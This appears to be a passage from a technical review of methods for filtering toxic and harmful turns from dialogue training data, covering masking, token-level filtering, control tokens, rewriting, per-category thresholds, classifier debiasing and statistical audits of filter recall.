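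Ordinary training on the same Reddit text produced the most toxic output. The original model produced the least, but a simple classifier built on its internal state was the worst at recognising toxic comments. The masked and penalised models recognised toxicity better than the model with ordinary training and produced significantly less toxic text. Adding only the non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the gain came from including the toxic text. Masking seems to avoid much of the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found, in which heavier filtering made models worse at detecting abuse.

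Penalising flagged text is riskier than masking it when the filter is inaccurate, because each false flag trains the model to avoid ordinary language. The penalised model had a perplexity of 17.9 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.1 for the masked one. Wang and colleagues used a small model and tested sentences in Reddit documents rather than turns in chatbot dialogues.

If the filter misses a harmful turn near a flagged one, masking leaves the missed turn in and the model still learns to write it, whereas removing the whole dialogue would remove it too. A developer could reduce this risk by applying a stricter threshold to replies that follow a flagged request.

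### Filtering single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, goes further and filters parts of sentences. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. Their method has three steps.

First, they labelled a sample of tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity, so that it covered whole phrases like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

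Second, they used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It combines two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words before and after a word like "virus" can show whether it is a medical or a computing term. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text.

Third, they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. In one version they masked the loss on medical tokens, and in the other they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder to keep them out of the model's input.

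Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing power it takes to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model with token removal, it took less than 1/7,000 of the power used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, it took about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

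Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After training on examples of refused health questions, the model refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. With masking alone, the model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

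These results depend on good labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold compensated for a poor classifier but also hurt the model's performance on everything else. *DETER* (2026), which uses the same token filter, reports that the threshold that gave its document classifier the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus, and that a model regains ability quickly if even a few get through.

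Token filtering may work less well on abuse than on medical content. Rathi and Radford suggest that their models learned to refuse by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A threat can consist entirely of familiar words, so removing those words from one message won't make threats unfamiliar to a model. For dialogue, masking whole sentences or turns seems more promising. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse as token filters than those trained on token labels, so a developer might be able to skip the expensive step of labeling individual tokens.

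### Marking the text instead of deleting it

In 2023, Google marked some of the training text for its PaLM 2 language model with control tokens, special symbols that indicate a text's toxicity. According to Arnett and colleagues, it created these tokens using scores from a fixed version of Perspective. A model trained this way learns how probable a text is given its token, so the developer can later put the low-toxicity token in front of a prompt to make non-toxic text more likely.

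Marking keeps all the text, but the model still learns to write abuse. Wang and colleagues point out that people with access to the weights can manipulate the symbols, for instance by choosing the one that marks toxic text. *Safety Pretraining* also uses a warning symbol, inserting it at a random 5% of positions in each unsafe segment. While the model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that are likely to lead to the symbol, but anyone running their own copy of the model can switch that procedure off.

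A developer can also set flagged text aside. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of 320 billion tokens in which documents with a toxicity score above 3 form a separate subset. The team did not train on that subset but published it, along with the toxicity score of every document. This requires little beyond storage and lets later users choose a different threshold or restore documents the filter wrongly flagged.

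### Adding warnings and rewriting

Arnett and colleagues had a stronger reason to keep flagged text. They work with public-domain books and newspapers, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and can't replace deleted text with more from the web. An existing toxicity classifier did badly on this material, reacting to capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army".

Their own classifier, Celadon, gives each text a score from 0 to 3 for racism, sexism, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence. The total decides what happens:

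| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the text unchanged |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else | Add a content warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Rewrite the text |

The language model Llama 3.1 writes the warnings and the new versions without access to Celadon's scores. If it classifies a text as harmless, it can note this in the warning or return the text unchanged, so texts that Celadon wrongly flagged get a second check. Celadon scores 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama 3.1, so using Celadon first saves most of the processing time.

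A score of 3 means that a text openly promotes hatred or violence. The scores are added up, so a text with a 3 for both racism and religious bias totals only 6 and gets only a warning. Rewriting requires problems in at least three categories, so a long book with several mild faults could be rewritten while a purely racist pamphlet is left unchanged.

The evidence for the method is also limited. Celadon was trained on Llama 3.1's labels, and its weighted accuracy of 70% to 75% measures agreement with those labels. People labelled only 15 passages. Arnett and colleagues don't report training a model on the finished text, so their results don't show whether the warnings and rewrites make a model safer.

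*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tested models trained on rewritten text. Rewriting the corpus made the models substantially less toxic but slightly lowered the quality of their writing. The paper relied mainly on automatic measures of quality and acknowledges that it needs more human checks of whether the rewriting preserved the meaning.

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites chatbot replies before users see them. They used 1,250 conversations written for the test, each with one prompt and one reply. The system rewrote the roughly 120 replies that Microsoft's filter flagged, then ran the filter again, and all but about three passed. Users would have seen the same number of harmful replies if the system had blocked the flagged ones instead.

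But some rewritten replies on sensitive subjects left out support information that could matter for the user's safety. A developer who rewrites a conversation about self-harm could therefore produce text that passes the filter but trains a model to respond worse.

### Reading more of the conversation

Some replies are harmful only because of what came before them. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) describes a dataset of such replies, including careless answers to people with depression. Its makers excluded openly toxic replies by removing any that Detoxify scored above 0.3, so running Detoxify on single replies at that threshold would miss every unsafe reply left in the dataset.

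A filter can judge each turn separately while still using the context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) splits each dialogue into one example per turn, containing the turn to judge and all the turns before it, up to 31 in one of its datasets. This makes it possible to mask or remove individual turns, but the filter has to process early turns many times.

A filter can read everything and still miss toxic content. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* tested Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 discussions among programmers. It correctly passed all 696 harmless discussions but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

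The GitHub team got better labels by asking people to check the verdicts most likely to be wrong. A smaller model judged each discussion and scored eight features, such as rising tension, subtle criticism and signs of agreement. A second program used those scores to predict mistakes, and flagged 80 of the 898 discussions, including 54 of the 78 that the model had mislabelled. If reviewers corrected all 54, the error rate would fall from 8.7% to 2.7%. In the team's main collection of about 124,000 discussions, people had to review only about 1.5%.

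Comparing the labels from two models worked much worse. The second model disagreed with the first on 87 discussions, but the first was wrong in only four of them. The second model must therefore have repeated the first model's other 74 errors. Agreement between filters is weak evidence that a label is correct if the filters tend to make the same mistakes.

A developer can also consider a user's other messages when filtering a message. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) tested this as a way to protect a chatbot that learns from the public. When half the users were trolls, removing all data from suspicious users gave an error rate of 23%, while a method that also evaluated individual messages gave 12%. With no trolls, the rates were 6% and 5%. In a dialogue dataset, a filter that often misclassifies messages in a dialect could mark that dialect's speakers as suspicious and remove their harmless messages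 too.

### A cheap filter and a stronger judge

A developer can also filter in two stages, as ShareTrawl does, with a strong model checking only what a lightweight filter flags. The lightweight filter should therefore have high recall.

The earlier example had a million turns, 2% of them harmful. At its lower threshold, the cheap filter catches 95% of the harmful turns and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would send 117,000 turns to the second model. Suppose that model confirms 90% of the harmful turns it receives and 5% of the harmless ones:

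| Method | Harmful turns caught | Harmless turns flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, middle threshold | 16,000 | 29,400 | 35% |
| Cheap filter, then stronger model | 17,100 | 4,900 | 78% |

With these invented rates for the second model, the method catches more harmful text and wrongly flags far less text. The second model is expensive to run, but it reads less than an eighth of the data.

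A badly chosen first stage can undo this advantage. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful patterns in chatbot behaviour, used a cheap model to select WildChat messages on relevant subjects before stronger models judged them. The cheap model received each user message without its context and classified most follow-up questions as requests for information. Only 9.6% of second messages passed, and a rejection ended the search of that conversation, so few later turns reached the stronger models.

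O'Brien and colleagues also used the second stage to make up for some of the loss. In the last part of training, they replaced the removed documents with others that their word list had flagged but their classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. A developer could do the same for dialogues by replacing discarded conversations about distress with ones that a second judge had approved.

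### A threshold for each category

A single threshold treats all harms as equally serious. If a score $p$ is a well-calibrated probability that a turn is harmful, a developer can choose the threshold from the relative cost of each mistake. Let $\lambda_c$ be the cost of missing a harmful turn in category $c$, relative to the cost of one false flag. Keeping the turn has an expected cost of $p\lambda_c$, and removing it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Removing it is therefore better when

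$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda_c}$$

If a miss is as bad as a false flag, the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, as a developer might decide for sexual content about children, the threshold is 0.01. Removing whole dialogues makes false flags worse, which raises the threshold. A developer who doesn't care about a category can switch it off.

The formula only works if the scores are calibrated separately for each category, which takes labelled examples. These are hard to find for rare harms. Self-harm appeared in 0.09% of the OpenAI traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, so finding 100 examples by random sampling would take about 111,000 messages.

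### Debiasing the classifier

Dixon and colleagues reduced false flags on identity mentions by adding harmless examples containing the affected words to the training data, though most of the bias remained. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several other methods. They trained the same transformer on all or part of a set of 86,000 labelled tweets and measured false flags on three kinds of harmless tweet.

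One method trains the classifier alongside a crude one that uses only suspect features, such as the number of swear words. The main classifier gains little from relying on those same features, so it should learn to use other evidence. Another method keeps only a third of the training tweets, either those that are hard for a classifier or those that are easy.

The last method changes the labels. The team had GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets in White-aligned English. If a tweet had a "toxic" label but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to "non-toxic". They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that had been labeled toxic.

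| Method | False flags, identity mentions | False flags, swear words | False flags, African American English | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 92.3 |
| Crude classifier for swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | not tested | 85.6 |
| Crude classifier for dialect | not tested | not tested | 16.1% | 92.3 |
| Training on hard tweets | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 92.6 |
| Training on easy tweets | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 91.9 |
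| Relabelling with dialect information | not tested | not tested | 12.7% | 91.6 |

Several methods reduced one kind of error but increased another. The crude classifier for swear words cut false flags on harmless swearing by a third, but raised them on identity mentions and lowered overall accuracy. Training on easy tweets helped with identity mentions but worsened the dialect bias. A developer who measured only one kind of bias could easily choose a method that makes another worse.

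Relabelling reduced the dialect bias most, and it also helped on tweets by people who had reported their own race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American writers and 7.2% of those by White writers. After relabelling, the rates were 10.6% and 6.9%. Training on hard tweets did nearly as well in the dialect test, but it left the gap between the two groups of writers almost unchanged, with rates of 11.7% and 6.4%.

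The relabelling result warrants caution. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% on average. GPT-3 sometimes removed a swear word along with the dialect, so some labels may have changed because the rewritten tweet was politer. The test labels may share the bias the method is meant to correct, which makes the small drop in F1 hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues warn against using machine rewriting this way in practice and recommend labels from people who speak the dialect.

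In earlier work, adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if the dialect can be predicted from its internal state, reportedly brought only small improvements.

### Separate thresholds for groups

Setting a different threshold for each group doesn't require retraining the filter, but whether it helps depends on why a group's harmless texts score too high. Suppose a filter's scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and group A's harmless texts average 0 while its harmful ones average 2. A threshold of 1.88 gives a false-flag rate of 3% and a recall of 55%.

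If all of group B's scores are 0.5 higher, the same threshold flags 8.4% of the group's harmless texts. Raising B's threshold to 2.38 gives both groups the same false-flag rate and the same recall. But if only B's harmless texts score higher, the new threshold cuts recall from 55% to 35%. The filter then misses more abuse in text from the group the change was meant to protect, and only a better classifier can reduce both false flags and missed abuse.

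This remedy also requires knowing which group a text belongs to, which is fairly easy for languages but much harder for dialects. A separate threshold based on the dialect program that Deas and colleagues checked would mostly apply to the wrong texts.

### How to audit a filter

To find out whether any of these changes worked, a developer can follow this procedure, which measures both false flags and misses:

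1. Write down the harm policy, the version of the filter, its thresholds and the removal rule before choosing any examples.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged dialogues and another from the unflagged ones. Take extra examples from rare categories, long dialogues and groups that the filter may treat unfairly, and record how likely each dialogue was to be chosen.
3. Have at least two people read each whole dialogue without seeing the filter's verdict. They should mark the harmful turns, name the category and decide whether the other turns are worth keeping. For text in a dialect, include people who speak it.
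4. Let the reviewers answer "depends on the context". Schneider and colleagues needed such a category, and also met cases like a user who pasted abusive messages and asked the chatbot to detect toxicity in them.
5. Weight the answers to match the full dataset, then report false flags and misses by category, dialogue length and group, with the number of examples behind each figure.
6. Repeat the audit after any change to the filter or the source of the dialogues.

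The unflagged sample is essential, because it's the only source of information about misses. Suppose the filter flagged $N_1$ dialogues and passed $N_0$. Reviewers find that a share $q$ of the flagged sample and a share $m$ of the unflagged sample are harmful. If the samples are random,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_1 q}{N_1 q + N_0 m}, \qquad \text{false-flag rate} = \frac{N_1(1-q)}{N_1(1-q)+N_0(1-m)}$$

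For example, a filter might flag 5,000 of 100,000 dialogues. Reviewers check a sample from each group and judge 240 of 400 flagged dialogues (60%) and 10 of 1,000 unflagged ones (1%) harmful. The filter would then have caught about 3,000 harmful dialogues and missed 950, a recall of 76%, and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless ones. But the 95% interval for the 1% estimate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Because the unflagged group is so large, that puts recall anywhere from 63% to 87%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged sample.

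### What a sample with no misses can prove

Reviewers may find no misses at all, which doesn't mean that there are none. If a share $p$ of cases are misses, the chance of finding none in $n$ random cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a filter has no misses in $n$ random cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about $3/n$. The bound is 0.5% for 600 cases and 10% for 30. An audit that splits 600 dialogues into 20 groups of 30 therefore provides very little information about each group.

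*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used the rule of three in a study of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automatic systems' verdicts. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The sample therefore contained no conversation in which Ash failed to give these resources to a user at risk, and by the rule of three, such failures make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations.

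The 0.5% bound is a share of all conversations, not of the people at risk. In 20,000 conversations, it would allow up to 100 failures. If 1% of the conversations involve risk, as in the sample, there are about 200 of them, so the system could fail in half of those and stay within the bound. The sample suggests that failures are rare across conversations in general, but its six cases involving risk are too few to show much about how often the system fails when someone is at risk.

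A language model judged each conversation in the same sample four times and flagged it if at least three verdicts were positive. It flagged all six cases and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so about half of its flags were correct. Its measured recall is 100%, but the 95% interval runs from 54.1% to 100%.

In a separate part of the study, Stamatis and colleagues used this judge to look for cases that Ash's safety classifier had missed. That classifier has two stages, a fast one with high recall and a slower language model that checks the first stage's flags. The judge flagged 800 conversations, of which Ash's classifier had detected 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. The classifier's recall on the flagged conversations was therefore at most 85%, a figure that assumes all 456 of its detections were correct.

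The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that its classifier missed. The other three involved self-injury. The paper calculates a failure rate of 0.38% by dividing those three by all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which clinicians found no such risk. The three make up 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. Several of the researchers, including Stamatis, work for the company that makes Ash. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data.

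A dataset builder who wanted to show that a filter misses at most 5% of dialogues about self-harm would need to test it on about 60 such dialogues and find no misses. If 1% of all dialogues are about self-harm, finding 60 would mean reading about 6,000 randomly chosen dialogues.
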